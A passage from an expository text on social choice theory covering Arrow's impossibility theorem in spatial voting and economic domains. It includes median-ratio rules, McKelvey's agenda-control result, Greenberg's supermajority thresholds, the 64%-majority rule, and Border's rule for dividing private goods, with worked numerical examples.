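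For some triples, the center is far away. The circle through (0, 0), (4, 1) and (8, 0), for example, has its center at (4, −7.5). If both quantities must be between 0 and 8, for ideal points as well as policies, nobody can rank (4, 1) last of the three. Ehlers and Storcken point out that the earlier proofs relied on an unbounded policy space, whereas governments face budget constraints. Their own proof uses triangles whose angles are all less than 90 degrees. The center of the circle through the corners of such a triangle lies inside the triangle, and so inside any convex set that contains the corners. For (2, 2), (6, 2) and (4, 6), it is (4, 3.5). Such triangles fit into any ball inside the policy set, however small. Ehlers and Storcken use them to find a dictator over each ball, which is how they reach their result for compact, convex policy sets.

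Their theorem also covers many sets that are not convex, but the interior of the set must be in one piece. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, the policy set is two separate squares. The first coordinate is between 0 and 1 in both squares, and the second is between 0 and 1 in the first square and between 9 and 10 in the second. Society ranks policies within the first square as voter 1 does, ranks those within the second as voter 2 does, and follows voter 1 in any comparison between the squares. Anyone whose ideal point is in one square prefers every policy in that square to every policy in the other, so society's ranking is transitive, and neither voter is a dictator. If a line segment connects the two squares, every rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition again has a dictator.

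### Linear preferences over two goods

A nondictatorial rule is possible when preferences over the two goods are linear, meaning that each person ranks bundles by aL + bP, with a and b fixed and positive. Such a person would give up a/b units of parkland for one more unit of library services, however much they have of either. In the table above, only the rows with c = 0 show linear preferences. Together with their mirror images, these rows give seven rankings of (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), so the three bundles no longer form a free triple. With linear preferences, (2, 2) is never the best of the three.

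Kalai and colleagues found that society can adopt the preference of the person with the median ratio. For example, if residents A, B and C have ratios of 1/3, 3/4 and 3, society can adopt B's preference.

| Resident | Ratio | Ranking of (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | (1, 4), (2, 2), (4, 1) |
| B | 3/4 | (1, 4), (4, 1), (2, 2) |
| C | 3 | (4, 1), (2, 2), (1, 4) |

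The median ratio is B's, so society ranks (1, 4) first, (4, 1) second and (2, 2) third. Majority voting gives the same ranking. A and B prefer (1, 4) to each of the other two bundles, while B and C prefer (4, 1) to (2, 2).

When one bundle has more parkland and the other has more library services, moving from the first to the second means trading parkland for library services at some rate. A resident favors the trade if their ratio is above that rate and opposes it if their ratio is below. Every such vote therefore divides residents into those with ratios above the rate and those with ratios below it, and the resident with the median ratio is always on the winning side. Although the bundles have two dimensions, the preferences differ along only one, so Black's reasoning about the median applies to the ratios.

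As with the median peak, the median resident is not a dictator, because society would adopt C's ratio of 3 if B's ratio rose to 4.

With an even number of residents there may be two middle ratios, and society has to settle the tie without violating IIA. Averaging the two violates it. Suppose two residents have ratios of 1 and 3, which average to 2. Society then favors giving up 1.5 units of parkland for a unit of library services. If the higher ratio falls to 1.6, the average is 1.3 and society opposes the trade, although neither resident has changed their mind about it. Always choosing the smaller ratio avoids this. Another solution is to add phantom voters. Bossert and Weymark (1993), in *An Alternative Characterization of Paretian Generalized Median Social Welfare Functions*, give each phantom a fixed ratio and take the median of the residents' and phantoms' ratios together. A phantom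 may care about only one of the two goods. If the social preference must itself be linear and strictly monotonic, these phantom-voter rules are exactly the ones that satisfy anonymity, IIA and the Pareto condition.

The method fails with a third good, such as sports fields, because a linear preference then has three weights and describing it takes two ratios. A resident ranks the bundles containing only one unit of library services, only one unit of parkland and only one sports field by their weights. The weights can be in any order, so the bundles form a free triple. If the residents' weights for libraries, parks and sports fields are (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), majority voting produces Condorcet's cycle, in which libraries beat parks, parks beat sports fields, and sports fields beat libraries.

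Taking the median for each good separately also fails. Measured against sports fields, the three residents value libraries at 3, 1/2 and 2/3, and parks at 2, 3/2 and 1/3. The medians are 2/3 for libraries and 3/2 for parks, so society prefers a unit of parkland to a unit of library services. If the third resident comes to care less about sports fields, with weights of 4 for libraries, 2 for parks and 1 for sports fields, the medians become 3 for libraries and 2 for parks, and society prefers library services. No resident's ranking of libraries against parks has changed, so this rule violates IIA. Kalai and colleagues proved that linear preferences over three or more goods form a saturating domain, so every rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition has a dictator. Expected-utility preferences over lotteries are also linear, with the prizes' utilities as weights.

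### How similar preferences have to be

Linear preferences over two goods are a tiny part of all continuous, monotonic preferences. (Monotonic here means that people prefer a bundle with more of every good, which is weaker than strict monotonicity.) Redekop (1991), in *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains*, showed that a nondictatorial rule can satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition only on a domain that is small in a precise sense.

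Redekop proved that if the same preferences are permitted for everyone, a nondictatorial rule with the two properties can exist only if the set of permitted preferences is nowhere dense. Suppose a questionnaire lists finitely many pairs of bundles and asks which bundle in each pair a person prefers. The set is nowhere dense if, whenever some continuous, monotonic preference fits the answers, we can add finitely many questions and answers so that some continuous, monotonic preference still fits them all but no preference in the set does.

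Even a great deal of agreement may not prevent dictatorship. If all residents give the same answers to a million questions of this kind, but may hold any continuous, monotonic preference that fits those answers, every rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition still has a dictator.

In the proof, as Le Breton and Weymark present it, a person's utility can be raised slightly near some bundle, keeping the preference monotonic, without reversing any of the million answers, because the answers are strict and there are finitely many of them. Among bundles that are very close together, people can therefore rank any three in any strict order, unless one of the bundles has at least as much of every good as another. This yields a dictator over the bundles in some small area around each point. The areas overlap, so the dictator is the same person everywhere. If this person prefers a distant bundle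 x to y, we can usually get from y to x in small steps that the dictator regards as improvements. Society agrees at every step, so by transitivity it prefers x to y. Bundles that contain none of some good need a separate argument.

Being nowhere dense is necessary for avoiding a dictator, but it is far from sufficient. The continuous, strictly monotonic and convex preferences in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues are nowhere dense, as Le Breton and Weymark note, because one can always add questions with answers that violate convexity. Redekop's 1991 result therefore does not cover the preferences that economists most often assume. He later obtained similar results for narrower classes. His *Social welfare functions on parametric domains* (1993) considers preferences that depend smoothly on a list of numbers, such as the weights in a linear preference. Under some regularity conditions, there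 is still a dictator if each person's list has at least three numbers and these can vary freely within some range, however narrow. A linear preference over two goods has only two weights, which fits with the median ratio working in that case.

Redekop's argument for continuous, monotonic preferences depends on changing a preference near one bundle while leaving it almost the same elsewhere. Analytic utility functions do not allow this, because their values in one small area determine their values everywhere. Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, found that Arrow's conditions still imply a dictator when the usual preferences for public goods are restricted to analytic ones. The free triples are the same as before, so the argument from a chain of overlapping triples still works.

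## Majority and supermajority voting on several policy dimensions

Arrow's conditions require a ranking of all policies, but a council that sets its library and parks budgets only has to find one acceptable pair. A natural standard is that the pair be unbeaten, meaning that no majority prefers another. Majority voting satisfies IIA, the Pareto condition and anonymity, so with two budgets majority preferences must sometimes be intransitive. This intransitivity would matter little if an unbeaten policy always existed. On a line, the median peak is unbeaten, but in two or more dimensions there is usually no unbeaten policy unless the council requires more than a simple majority to change policy.

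### Three ideal points in a triangle

Suppose three council members, A, B and C, have Euclidean preferences over library services and parkland, with ideal points (2, 2), (6, 2) and (4, 6). For any policy that is not on the line segment between A's and B's ideal points, the nearest point on the segment is closer to both ideal points, so A and B would both vote for that point over the policy. An unbeaten policy would therefore have to lie on this segment and, by the same argument, on the segments between B's and C's ideal points and between A's and C's. The three sides of a triangle have no point in common, so every policy loses to some other policy by at least two votes to one.

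The table shows how far each member's ideal point is from four policies.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| (4, 1.5) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| (7, 3.5) | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| (1, 7) | 5.1 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Each policy beats the one above it by two votes to one. A and B vote for the first change, B and C for the second, and A and C for the third. But all three members prefer the starting policy, (4, 3), to the final one, (1, 7).

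Each member's preference is continuous and convex, but the majority preference is not convex. The policies that beat (4, 3) form three petals, one pointing across each side of the triangle, and some mixtures of policies from different petals do not beat (4, 3), so Sonnenschein's theorem that a continuous, convex preference has a best element does not apply.

### When simple majority rule has an unbeaten policy

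In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when an unbeaten policy exists. Miller (2014) explains the result for Euclidean preferences in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. If more than half of the ideal points lie strictly on one side of some line through a policy, a small step toward that side, perpendicular to the line, brings the policy closer to all of them, so a majority prefers the new policy. An unbeaten policy must therefore be a median in every direction. With an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points, the policy must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must pair off so that the policy lies on the segment between each pair's ideal points.

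Suppose, for example, that five members have ideal points (4, 4), (2, 4), (7, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 8). The first member's ideal point, (4, 4), lies directly between those of the second and third members and directly between those of the fourth and fifth. The first member opposes any change from (4, 4), and at most one member of each pair supports it, so it gets at most two votes. Here the majority ranks all policies exactly as the first member does. But if the third member wants one more unit of parkland, so that their ideal point is (7, 5), then (3.9, 4.5) beats (4, 4) by three votes to two.

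Four voters on a plane always have an unbeaten policy. If their ideal points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, it is the point where the diagonals cross. Otherwise it is the ideal point inside the triangle formed by the other three. With a larger even number of voters, there is usually no unbeaten policy, because several lines would again have to meet at one point. An unbeaten policy may tie with others. For example, when the four ideal points are the corners of a square, the center ties two to two with a policy slightly to its right. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) show that when an even number of voters have Euclidean preferences and there is a single unbeaten policy in the interior of the policy set, a finite series of majority votes can reach it from any other policy.

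The difficulty extends beyond Euclidean preferences. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, studied voters with convex preferences and differentiable utility functions. He found that the known conditions for avoiding majority cycles fail in several dimensions if tastes differ even modestly, and that for most purposes they are probably about as restrictive as unanimity. The reason is that if three voters want to move away from some policy on a plane in three directions that do not all fit into one half of the plane, there are three nearby policies that they rank in Condorcet's cycle.

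### How far the cycles reach

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when voters have Euclidean preferences and no policy is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends this result to much more general preferences, for almost any two policies. Someone who controls the agenda and knows how everyone will vote can therefore obtain almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

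For example, the circle inscribed in the triangle formed by A, B and C has its center at about (4, 3.24) and a radius of about 1.24. The triangle's sides extend to three lines, and any policy x lies on the same side of at least one of them as the center does. The two members whose ideal points are on that line like x and its mirror image across the line equally, so they prefer a policy slightly closer to the line than the mirror image to x. That policy is also farther from the center than x is. By repeating this step, the agenda setter can move the council as far from the center as they like. Any given policy beats all policies that are far enough out, so the agenda setter can propose the policy they want last and it will win.

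Miller uses the same idea for larger electorates. A median line has at most half of the ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For three voters, it is the inscribed circle. No policy loses to another that is more than two yolk radii farther from the yolk's center. If the yolk is small, moving far from the center takes many successive votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the policy space. In simulations with randomly scattered ideal points, the yolk's average radius for several hundred voters was about a quarter of that for most small groups. But if voters form two tight clusters, as members of the US House of Representatives do, the yolk can be much larger and lie against the majority's cluster. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving the outcome toward the center is much easier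 than moving it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

A council can also avoid cycles by voting on one budget at a time. A, B and C would then choose the median of each quantity, which is (4, 2). No proposal that changes only one quantity beats (4, 2), but (5.5, 3) beats it with the votes of B and C. The result also depends on how the council defines the issues. If it votes separately on the sum and the difference of the two quantities, it chooses the median sum, 8, and the median difference, 0, which gives (4, 4).

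### Requiring a larger majority

A different remedy is to require more votes for a change. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, called a policy a d-majority equilibrium if no other policy has the support of at least d of the n voters against it. Voters who are indifferent do not count as supporters of the change. He proved that if the set of policies is compact and convex and has m dimensions, a d-majority equilibrium exists for every profile of continuous and convex preferences exactly when

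d > (m/(m + 1)) n.

The required majority must therefore exceed half of the voters on a line, two thirds on a plane and three quarters in three dimensions.

With Euclidean preferences, there is a short geometric proof using the smallest convex set that contains a group's ideal points (a segment for two voters, a triangle for three). If a policy is outside this set, the whole group prefers the nearest point in the set. If it is inside, no change pleases every member. A policy is therefore a d-majority equilibrium if it belongs to the corresponding set for every group of d voters. By Helly's theorem, finitely many convex sets in m dimensions have a point in common if every m + 1 of them do. Take any m + 1 groups of d voters. Each leaves out n − d voters, so together they leave out at most (m + 1)(n − d), which is less than n when d satisfies the inequality above. Some voter therefore belongs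 to all m + 1 groups, and that voter's ideal point is in all m + 1 sets.

For A, B and C, m is 2 and n is 3, so d must be greater than 2. When a change needs two votes, the sets are the three sides of the triangle, which have no common point. When it needs three, the only set is the whole triangle, and every policy in it is unbeaten. With 100 voters at each corner, 200 votes can replace any policy, but no policy inside the triangle can lose if a change needs 201. *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes the general version of this example, in which the ideal points of m + 1 voters are the corners of a simplex, the counterpart of a triangle in m dimensions. The example shows that the bound cannot be lower.

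Greenberg also considered T separate alternatives that people may rank in any way. An unbeaten alternative is then guaranteed if and only if d exceeds ((T − 1)/T) n. For three alternatives the threshold is two thirds, the same as for the filled triangle, so allowing compromises among them does not lower it. But 100 alternatives require a majority of more than 99%, while two thirds plus one vote is enough on a plane with infinitely many policies, because convexity makes the threshold depend on the number of dimensions instead of the number of alternatives.

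This helps less when there are many dimensions. Crès and Ünver point out that election platforms may cover dozens of issues, yet constitutions and corporate charters very rarely require majorities above 70%. They suggest that a few ideological dimensions may underlie the many issues. In nearly every U.S. Congress, two dimensions account for more than 80% of the variation in legislators' votes on most issues. The worst case is also unusual. With 435 voters and two policy dimensions, a 291-vote rule is needed to guarantee an unbeaten policy, but Miller found that a 230-vote rule was enough both for a scattered set of ideal points and for one with two clusters.

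### The 64% majority

If voters' ideal points are spread evenly over the triangle instead of gathered at its corners, their average lies a third of the way from each side to the opposite corner. A line through the average parallel to a side cuts off a smaller triangle with two thirds of the height, and so 4/9 of the area, leaving 5/9 of the voters on the other side. No line through the average divides the voters more unequally, so no proposal can win more than 5/9 of the votes against the average. With 300 voters, that is about 167 votes, compared with the 200 that can defeat any policy when the voters are at the corners.

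For voters spread evenly over any convex set in m dimensions, the largest possible share against the average is

1 − (m/(m + 1))^m.

| Dimensions | Share a challenger can reach, any continuous and convex preferences | Share a challenger can reach against the average, ideal points spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/9, or 55.6% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 37/64, or 57.8% |
| Limit as m grows | 100% | 1 − 1/e, or 63.2% |

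The 64% in the title of Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) comes from the last figure. They allow an uneven spread of ideal points, provided the density is concave over a convex set, so voters may become sparser toward the edges but cannot form separate clusters. The region under the graph of such a density is a convex set with one more dimension, so the bound is the formula above with m + 1 in place of m, and its limit is the same. They also require individual preferences to be such that, for any two policies, a line (or a plane, in three dimensions) separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other, as the perpendicular bisector does for Euclidean preferences.

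In 1991 Caplin and Nalebuff weakened the condition on the distribution. They used a theorem of András Prékopa and Christer Borell about how the number of voters varies between parallel slices of a distribution. The theorem reduces the problem to one dimension for each direction in which a challenger might move away from the average.

Under these conditions, a 64% rule eliminates cycles. Suppose at least 64% of voters prefer y to x. If the voter with the average ideal point did not share this preference, that voter would be on the other side of the line separating the two groups, and a parallel line through the average ideal point would have at least 64% of voters on one side. That is impossible, so the average voter also prefers y to x. Since this voter's preferences are transitive, 64% votes cannot form a cycle.

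### What a larger majority gives up

Greenberg's theorem, by contrast, guarantees an unbeaten policy but does not prevent cycles among the others. People with continuous and convex preferences can rank points on a circle in any order. Suppose ten people rank ten such points by going around the circle, each starting one point after the previous person. Then every point loses to a neighboring one by nine votes to one. A rule that requires seven votes still has an unbeaten policy somewhere on the plane, but votes on an agenda of these ten points can cycle indefinitely.

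A larger required majority also leaves more pairs of policies undecided. With 100 voters at each corner of the triangle and a 201-vote rule, any policy inside the triangle that is already in place stays in place. Miller notes that many unbeaten policies make the outcome unresponsive to changes in voters' preferences and can lead to gridlock.

Society also cannot treat undecided pairs as ties and still have a transitive ranking. If A, B and C require unanimity, (4, 1.5) is undecided against both (4, 3) and (1, 7), because C disagrees with the other two each time. If these were ties, transitivity would make (4, 3) and (1, 7) equally good, but all three prefer (4, 3).

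## Dividing private goods among selfish people

Unlike a library, which all residents share, a loaf of bread that Ann eats is no longer available to Bob. When goods are private, an alternative is an allocation, which specifies how much of each good each person receives. Economists usually assume that people are selfish, meaning that each person ranks allocations only by their own bundle, and that preferences over bundles are continuous, strictly monotonic and convex. Under these assumptions, some rules satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition without a dictator, but they rely on allocations that leave somebody with nothing.

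Selfish people cannot share one set of admissible preferences, because Ann must be indifferent between any two allocations that give her the same bundle, while Bob may prefer one of them. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues about public goods assumes a shared set, so it does not apply here. Extending it is difficult because of pairs of alternatives that a person can rank in only one way. With public goods, everyone ranks such a pair alike, so the Pareto condition determines the social ranking. With private goods, one allocation may give Ann more of everything while the other gives Bob more of everything. Each can then rank the pair in only one way, but they disagree, so the Pareto condition does not apply.

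If there is only one private good, such as a cake, each selfish person can rank divisions in only one way, by the size of their own slice. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) point out in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* that only one profile is therefore possible. IIA only constrains how social rankings relate across different profiles, so here it rules nothing out. Society could rank divisions by the size of the smallest slice, which satisfies the Pareto condition and makes nobody a dictator. With two or more goods, tastes can differ and IIA matters again.

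### Arrow's mistake

Private goods do produce free triples. Suppose that x gives Ann and Bob each 1 loaf of bread and 4 glasses of wine, y gives them each 2 loaves and 2 glasses, and z gives them each 4 loaves and 1 glass. As we have seen, a person can rank these bundles in any order. Ann and Bob can do so independently, so Arrow's theorem yields a dictator over x, y and z.

Arrow noticed such triples in his 1951 book. The theorem in that book assumed only that one free triple exists, so he concluded that it covered private goods. But a free triple yields a dictator only over its own three alternatives. Julian Blau found the error in 1957, using an example much like the one above, in which one person decides among p, q and r but is overruled on s. Blau gave a correct statement of the theorem, and Arrow later found that one of its conditions was redundant. The version Arrow published in 1963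 does not cover private goods, because it assumes that people may rank all alternatives in any way, and selfishness rules out some rankings.

### Border's rule

Border (1983), in *Social welfare functions for economic environments with and without the pareto principle*, used Blau's idea to construct a rule for private goods that meets all of Arrow's conditions. Le Breton and Weymark describe it for two people. It sorts allocations into four groups:

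| Group | Ann receives | Bob receives | Who decides within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | something | something | Bob |
| 2 | something | nothing | Ann |
| 3 | nothing | something | Bob |
| 4 | nothing | nothing | nobody (there is only one such allocation) |

Society prefers every allocation in group 1 to every allocation in group 2, and so on down the table. Within each group, it adopts the preference of the person who decides for that group.

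The resulting ranking is transitive because it stacks four transitive rankings on top of one another. The rule satisfies IIA because the group an allocation belongs to does not depend on anyone's preferences. It also satisfies the Pareto condition because, for any two allocations, at least one person agrees with society's ranking. If both allocations are in the same group, this is the person who decides for that group. If they are in different groups, it is someone who receives something in the higher group and nothing in the lower one, such as Ann for groups 2 and 3.

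Bob is not a dictator, because society would rather give all the bread and wine to Ann than to Bob, and he prefers the reverse. Ann is not a dictator either, because Bob decides whenever both receive something. But Bob is nearly a dictator, since society would rather give Ann a crumb and Bob the rest than give each of them half.

### One dictator wherever everyone receives something

Every rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition has a dictator over the allocations in which everyone receives something. Border proved this for allocations that give everyone some of every good, and in 1989 Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton extended it to those that give everyone some of at least one good. The proof uses the local approach from the section on public goods, with two additional steps.

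A chain of free triples links any two pairs of bundles that Ann can rank either way, and the same is true for Bob. To link two pairs of allocations, we go through both chains at once, giving each person the next bundle in their own chain, so the chains must be equally long. Bordes and Le Breton therefore lengthened the chains with loops. For any two bundles that a person can rank either way, there are two more such that any three of the four form a free triple. Three of these bundles make a loop that returns to the starting pair after three steps, and all four make a loop of four steps. If Ann's chain is one step shorter than Bob's, we add a four-step loop to hers and a three-step loop to his. Loops can close larger gaps too, so one person dictates over all pairs of allocations that everybody can rank either way.

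The remaining pairs require a third allocation. Suppose Bob is the dictator. Let p give Ann (2, 2) and Bob (3, 3), and let q give Ann (3, 3) and Bob (2, 2). Each person can rank p and q in only one way. Let r give Ann (4, 1) and Bob (1, 4), and suppose both people care only about the total number of items they get. Bob has 6 items in p, 5 in r and 4 in q, so he prefers p to r and r to q. Both people could rank r either way against p and against q, so Bob dictates over these two pairs, and society also prefers p to r and r to q. By transitivity, society prefers p to q. By IIA, it prefers p to q in every profile, because nobody's ranking of p and q ever changes.

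This step fails if an allocation leaves somebody with nothing. Every other bundle is better than (0, 0), so no bundle could be above it under some of Ann's possible preferences and below it under others. Border's rule depends on this failure, which cannot occur if the alternatives include only allocations that give everyone something.

Even if the zero bundle is allowed, society can depart from the dictator's preference only when the allocation he prefers leaves someone else with nothing. Suppose Bob, the dictator, prefers x to y, and x gives everyone something. Adding a little of every good to everyone's bundle in y produces an allocation y′ that everyone prefers to y. If the additions are small enough, Bob still prefers x to y′ because his preference is continuous. Both x and y′ give everyone something, so society also prefers x to y′. Society prefers y′ to y because everyone does, so by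 transitivity it prefers x to y.

Border also examined rules that need not satisfy the Pareto condition. In an economy with finitely many people, if such a rule satisfies IIA and a weak condition against imposing social preferences regardless of what people want, then either society is indifferent between all allocations, there is a dictator, or there is an anti-dictator, whose every strict preference society reverses.

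### Requiring a best allocation

David Donaldson and John Weymark observed in 1988 that Border's rule has no best allocation in an ordinary economy. Suppose Ann and Bob have 5 loaves and 5 glasses to divide. Under the rule, moving goods from Ann to Bob is always an improvement as long as Ann keeps something. Leaving her a crumb is worse than leaving her half a crumb, but leaving her nothing is worse than either.

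In *Arrow's theorem for economic environments and effective social preferences* (1989), Donald Campbell required society to have a best allocation in every nonempty compact set. He showed that IIA and the Pareto condition then imply a dictator over all allocations, including those that leave people with nothing.

To see why, let Bob be the dictator over allocations that give everyone something, and suppose he prefers x to y. We have already seen that society agrees if x gives everyone something. If it doesn't, take a sequence of allocations that approaches x. Bob gets half of his bundle in x, then two thirds of it, then three quarters, and so on. Everyone else gets their bundle in x plus a small amount of every good that shrinks toward zero. Since Bob prefers x to y, his bundle in x cannot be empty, so every allocation in the sequence gives everyone something. Bob prefers each allocation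 to the one before, and so does society.

The sequence together with x is a compact set, so it has a best element for society. No member of the sequence can be best, because the next member is better, so x is best. As before, we can improve y slightly for everyone to get an allocation y′ that Bob still finds worse than x. By continuity, he also prefers allocations far enough along the sequence to y′, and society agrees because y′ and these allocations all give everyone something. Society finds x at least as good as these allocations, which it prefers to y′, and it prefers y′ to y. So it prefers x to y.

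Campbell's requirement is weaker than continuity of the social preference. Suppose society follows Bob's preference and uses Ann's to break his ties. Every nonempty compact set then has a best allocation, which is Ann's favorite among Bob's favorites. But the social preference is not continuous. When Bob is indifferent between two allocations, society prefers the one Ann prefers, and taking an arbitrarily small amount of bread from Bob in that allocation can reverse the social preference.

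If people can throw goods away, a feasible set that contains an allocation also contains every allocation that gives nobody more of any good. Le Breton and Weymark show that requiring society to have a best allocation only in compact sets of this kind, rather than in every compact set, still produces a dictator, provided that society prefers x to y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y.

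Campbell (1992), in *Transitive Social Choice in Economic Environments*, assumed that the social preference is continuous but did not assume the Pareto condition. He proved that the only rules that satisfy IIA are then dictatorships, inverse dictatorships and rules that produce the same ranking whatever people prefer.

### A fixed stock of goods

The arguments so far allow allocations with any total quantities. In an exchange economy, people divide a fixed stock, so an extra loaf for Ann means one less for Bob. The set of alternatives is much smaller, and an impossibility on a large set may not hold on part of it. But *Arrow's Theorem for Economic Domains and Edgeworth Hyperboxes* (Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton, 1995) proves that IIA and the Pareto condition still imply a dictator over the allocations that give everyone some of every good.

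With two people and two goods, this happens without any free triples. Suppose there are 5 loaves and 5 glasses to divide, and allocations x, y and z give Ann (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Bob then gets (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4). Ann can rank the three allocations in all 13 ways, but Bob can never rank y last, as we saw when the same three bundles were public goods. In general, if Ann's middle bundle lies below the line through her other two, Bob's lies above the line through his.

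Arrow's argument still works with profiles in which Bob does not put y last. Suppose Ann ranks the alternatives x, y, z and Bob ranks them y, z, x. Both prefer y to z, so society does too. If society prefers x to z, Ann is almost decisive for x over z. Otherwise society finds z at least as good as x, so by transitivity it prefers y to x, and Bob is almost decisive for y over x.

If it is Ann, further profiles make her almost decisive for every pair in the triple, and none of these profiles requires Bob to put y last. If it is Bob, similar profiles make him almost decisive for every pair except x over y and z over y. To show that he is also almost decisive for x over y, we add an allocation w that gives Ann (1.8, 3) and Bob (3.2, 2). Bob can rank w, x and y in any way, while Ann can never put w last. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that either Bob is almost decisive for every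 pair in this new triple or Ann is almost decisive for x over y. The second is impossible because Bob is already almost decisive for y over x. A similar allocation shows that Bob is almost decisive for z over y.

Some further steps turn "almost decisive" into "decisive", so each triple that one of the two can rank freely has a dictator. Chains of overlapping triples, some that Ann can rank freely and some that Bob can, then show that the dictator is the same person for every such triple. Pairs that Ann and Bob can each rank in only one way again need a third allocation. In the earlier example, p, q and r all divide 5 loaves and 5 glasses.

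With a third person, free triples reappear. Carol joins, and the stock is 7 loaves and 7 glasses:

| Allocation | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| y | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| z | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) |

Each person gets each of the three bundles once, so all of them can rank x, y and z in any way.

Bone (2000), in *A Simple Version and Extension of Arrow's Theorem in the Edgeworth Domain*, gives a short proof of a related result, that if society has a best allocation of a fixed stock, it gives everything to one person. Suppose instead that the best allocation is a in the table below, and that Ann and Bob each care only about how many items they get. In b, Ann has traded Bob a loaf for half a glass. In c, she has traded him half a loaf for a whole glass.

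| Allocation | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| b | (2, 3.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| c | (2.5, 4) | (2.5, 1) |

Ann prefers c to a and a to b, while Bob prefers b to a and a to c. If Ann valued a glass as much as three loaves, both would prefer b to a. Nobody's ranking of a and c would change, so society would still find a at least as good as c, and so prefer b to c. If instead Bob valued a loaf as much as three glasses, both would prefer c to a. Society would still find a at least as good as b, and so prefer c to b. But in both cases Ann prefers c to b and Bob prefers b to c, so IIA requires society to rank b and c the same way in both. Similar trades, if small enough, are possible from any allocation unless one person has everything.

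IIA also prevents society from considering whether Ann would rather have Bob's bundle than her own. Some of the welfare rankings discussed later relax this restriction.

### When everyone has the same tastes

If the stock is not fixed, a rule can have a dictator even when everybody always has the same tastes, because selfish people still compare different bundles. For example, allocations x, y and z might give Ann (1, 12), (2, 6) and (3, 4), and give Bob (4, 3), (6, 2) and (12, 1). Their shared taste can rank these six bundles in any order, so Ann may rank the allocations x, y, z while Bob ranks them z, y, x. James Redekop proved in 1993 that IIA and the Pareto condition imply a dictator in this setting, provided that everyone receives something and the shared taste can vary enough.

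Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule with no dictator for dividing a fixed stock of goods. Society ranks equal division first and ranks all other allocations as Ann does. The rule satisfies IIA because equal division always comes first. Ann is not a dictator because she would rather have more than an equal share, and society ranks equal division above any allocation that gives her more.

Convexity ensures that the rule satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose some other allocation gave everyone a bundle they preferred to an equal share. By convexity, the average of these bundles would be at least as good as the worst of them, and so better than an equal share. But the stock is fixed, so the average is an equal share, which is a contradiction.

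Unlike Border's rule, this rule always has a best allocation, although Ann still decides every comparison that does not involve equal division. It also depends on Ann and Bob having identical tastes. If Ann cares more about bread and Bob more about wine, both can gain by trading away from equal shares, so the Pareto condition requires society to prefer the resulting allocation to equal division.

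## Choosing only from convex or compact feasible sets

A town council that chooses one bundle of library services and parkland each year from those it can afford does not need to rank every pair of alternatives. We can restate Arrow's conditions for rules that only make such choices. How restrictive these conditions are then depends on which feasible sets can occur, and some natural families of sets allow rules that satisfy all the conditions. Some of these rules are sensible, but others are effectively dictatorships.

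### Arrow's conditions for choices

A choice rule picks one or more alternatives from each feasible set, given people's preferences. The conditions become:

- Arrow's choice axiom: suppose the feasible set shrinks while preferences stay the same. If some of the chosen alternatives are still available, the rule must choose exactly those.
- Independence: the choice from a feasible set depends only on how people rank the alternatives in it, as in Arrow's 1950 version of IIA.
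- The Pareto condition: the rule never chooses an alternative if everyone prefers another one in the set.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, meaning a person whose best feasible alternatives always include everything the rule chooses.

The choice axiom relates choices from different feasible sets under the same profile, while independence relates choices from the same feasible set under different profiles. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, illustrate the difference with seven voters. Two rank the candidates x, y, z, two rank them z, x, y, and three rank them y, z, x. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1, y wins with 8 points, against 7 for z and 6 for x. If z drops out and the voters count again, x beats y by four points to three. Recounting for each feasible set satisfies independence because only the available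 candidates enter the count, but it violates the choice axiom because y won before and is still available.

The voters could instead keep using the points from the full list of three. This satisfies the choice axiom but violates independence, as we saw with Arrow's club. Kretz and Puppe point out that Arrow's own version of that example, in which deleting a candidate turns a win into a tie, violates his choice axiom rather than independence.

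Plott defended independence on practical grounds in 1976. He argued that the result of almost any reasonable procedure, such as a vote or a negotiation, can depend only on people's preferences among the available options.

### Why the classic theorem needs small sets

Arrow proved in 1959 that if every non-empty finite set can be feasible, a rule satisfies the choice axiom exactly when, for each profile, it always chooses the best feasible alternatives according to some social ordering. In this ordering, x is at least as good as y if and only if the rule chooses x from {x, y}, whether or not it also chooses y.

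The sets with three elements make the ordering transitive. Suppose the rule chooses x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. If it chooses z from {x, y, z}, then by the choice axiom it must also choose y there, since it chooses y from {y, z}. If it chooses y from {x, y, z}, it must also choose x there, for the same reason. So it always chooses x from {x, y, z}, and therefore also from {x, z}. (Brandl and Brandt give up this transitivity when they study choices from convex sets of lotteries.)

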